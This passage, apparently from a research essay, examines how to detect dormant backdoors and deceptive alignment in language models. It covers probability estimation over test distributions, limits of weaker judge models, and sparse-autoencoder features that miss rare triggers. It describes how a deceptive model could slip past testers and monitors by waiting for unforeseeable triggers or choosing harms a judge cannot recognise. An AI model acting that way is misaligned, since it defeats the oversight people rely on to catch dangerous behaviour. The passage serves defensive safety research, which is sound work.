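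A trigger's probability can also be easy to estimate even when nobody can find the trigger. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string that looks random. Computing the hash is quick, but finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the 256-bit hash of its input equals one particular value. Importance sampling would find no examples and return zero. But a good hash function spreads its outputs almost evenly, so someone who recognised this structure could still estimate the probability at about $2^{-256}$, or one in $10^{77}$.

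That estimate applies to random inputs. An attacker who chose a password first and stored only its hash in the model could trigger the behaviour every time. To assess that risk, the researcher needs a target distribution on which the trigger is likely. Hilton suggests it might be possible to define such a distribution indirectly, for example as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. Nobody can draw samples from that distribution, but a method that estimates probabilities from a network's structure might not need samples.

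### Testing for deceptive alignment

A trigger can also be a conclusion that the model draws from its input. Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect that other details don't fit, such as the name of the president. Hilton's example is a case of *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with harmful aims behaves well during training so that it can pursue them later.

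The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes testing for dormant harmful behaviour without finding an input that triggers it. The testers define a distribution of inputs wide enough to include some that the model would misclassify as real opportunities to cause harm. They then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour over that distribution. A deceptive model should occasionally misclassify a test input in this way, so its probability should be higher than a harmless model's, even if both are tiny.

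For the 2032 example, the testers could randomise the president's name and every other detail they are unsure about. Suppose a document has to pass the model's checks on ten details, and 1% of the generated documents pass each check. If the details are independent, a document passes all ten checks with probability $10^{-20}$. A billion samples would almost certainly contain no such document. But if the testers could identify the parts of the network that check each detail, they could estimate the ten probabilities separately from about 10,000 documents and multiply them, as in ARC's example of three independent conditions.

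This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, which is difficult to establish from a network's structure. If all ten checks tested the same detail, the true probability would be 1% and the product would be far too low. The Alignment Research Center gives a similar example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function twice and compares the answers. The answers always agree, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

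The testers also have to specify the distribution. If realistic deployment inputs make up a share $\varepsilon$ of it, then

$$P_{\text{deployment}}(\text{catastrophe}) \le \frac{P_{\text{test}}(\text{catastrophe})}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-20}$, showing that the probability in deployment is below one in 1,000 requires showing that the probability in testing is below $10^{-23}$. A wider distribution is more likely to include the right inputs, but they make up a smaller share of it, which makes the required estimate more demanding.

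The testers' distribution may leave out some inputs altogether. A model might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve, or for an event that it can predict and the testers can't. If the testers' process never produces such an input, $\varepsilon$ is zero for the relevant part of deployment and the bound doesn't cover it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use the model's own knowledge of what it will encounter, but has no working method yet. Under its 2025 restatement of the plan, ARC would automatically adjust the input distribution to make catastrophe more likely while training the model to make it less likely. That would find weak points the testers hadn't thought of, but only among the distributions the procedure can express.

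Catastrophe is also hard to define. The proposal counts only behaviour that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth, and excludes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. A weaker but trusted AI system could judge each proposed action, with extra time and the chance to question the stronger model. It wouldn't need to recognise every catastrophe, since even a small chance of recognising one would leave some difference between deceptive and harmless models. But that difference would disappear if the deceptive model could identify catastrophic actions that the judge would never recognise and chose only those.

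False alarms are just as serious at these probabilities. If the judge wrongly reports a catastrophe once in a million harmless actions, the estimate is about one in a million for both models, and the deceptive model's additional $10^{-20}$ is too small to detect. The judge's false-alarm rate over the test distribution would have to be below the probability the testers hope to detect.

The Alignment Research Center notes that a deceptive model could also act harmfully at random, without a trigger, with the same low probability in testing and deployment. If that probability is one in 10 million, a million tests have about a 10% chance of exposing the behaviour, but a billion uses would produce about 100 harmful actions. Here, methods that estimate the probability of rare completions are more useful than a wider input distribution, because every input carries the same risk.

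### Features missing from the dictionary

Interpretability researchers may have no feature to explain for a dormant behaviour, because the features come from a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, usually from activations on ordinary text. If the trigger never appears in that text, the autoencoder is not trained on the activations that the trigger produces, and nothing in its training pushes it to learn a feature for them.

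Including the trigger a few times in the training data would barely help. Training minimises the average reconstruction error, so the benefit of a feature is roughly its firing rate multiplied by how much it reduces the error each time it fires. To be equally useful, a feature that fires on one token in 10 billion would have to reduce the error 100,000 times as much per firing as one that fires on one token in 100,000. Because the dictionary has limited room, it will usually learn the more common feature instead. The Alignment Research Center raises this problem for a feature representing "lethality", which might be crucial for predicting a catastrophe but almost useless for reconstructing ordinary activations.

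A researcher could find that every explanation in a dictionary of a million features has perfect precision and recall, however the inputs were sampled, and still know nothing about a behaviour that none of those features represents. If an input did contain the trigger for that behaviour, the autoencoder would have to approximate the new activations with unrelated features or leave them in its reconstruction error. A large error might be a useful warning, like the differences that Haselhorst and colleagues measure between two models, but the researcher would first need an input that produces it.

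Training the dictionary on wider data is the most direct remedy. Researchers could add adversarial prompts, text from unusual sources and known triggers from other models, and give rare groups more weight. The dictionary can learn a feature for a dormant behaviour only if the added data activate the relevant part of the network. Near misses do not activate an all-or-nothing trigger, so a single example of the trigger itself would be more useful than any number of them.

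*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make language models continue English text in French or German. Autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. Removing certain other features did suppress it. Even when the trigger is known, then, a claim that a feature causes the dormant behaviour needs an intervention on triggered inputs as well as a record of when the feature fires.

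Another remedy is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) does this by applying sparse autoencoders to differences in activations. Subtracting the activations cancels what the two versions share, which leaves more of the dictionary for what fine-tuning changed. But the method still needs inputs on which the change appears. If fine-tuning added an all-or-nothing trigger and altered nothing else, the two versions would behave identically on ordinary text. Comparing their weights would show that something had changed, but not which input activates it.

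The comparison also requires a clean earlier version. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger during pre-training that makes the model switch from English to French. Comparing this model before and after fine-tuning would probably miss the backdoor, because both versions contain it. Instead of an earlier version, the reference could be a clean model from the same family, as in some of Haselhorst and colleagues' tests, but the two models would then also differ in harmless ways.

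If researchers know which behaviour they are worried about, they can use it to design the proposal distribution. They could steer the model towards the behaviour, or search for inputs that activate a direction linked to it. Gaperon-8B shows how this can fail. After the Latin trigger, the signal to switch languages passes through the middle layers in directions separate from the ones that normally represent language. Probes for language still classify the text as English well into the later layers. A search scored by those probes would find no sign of French in these layers, even with the full trigger in the prompt.

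The probability of French words in the output would be a better score, because it has to rise once the backdoor activates. But it would guide the search towards the trigger only if some of the nine Latin tokens raised it without the others. Steering the model into French wouldn't reveal the trigger, since a model that knows French can write it without a backdoor.
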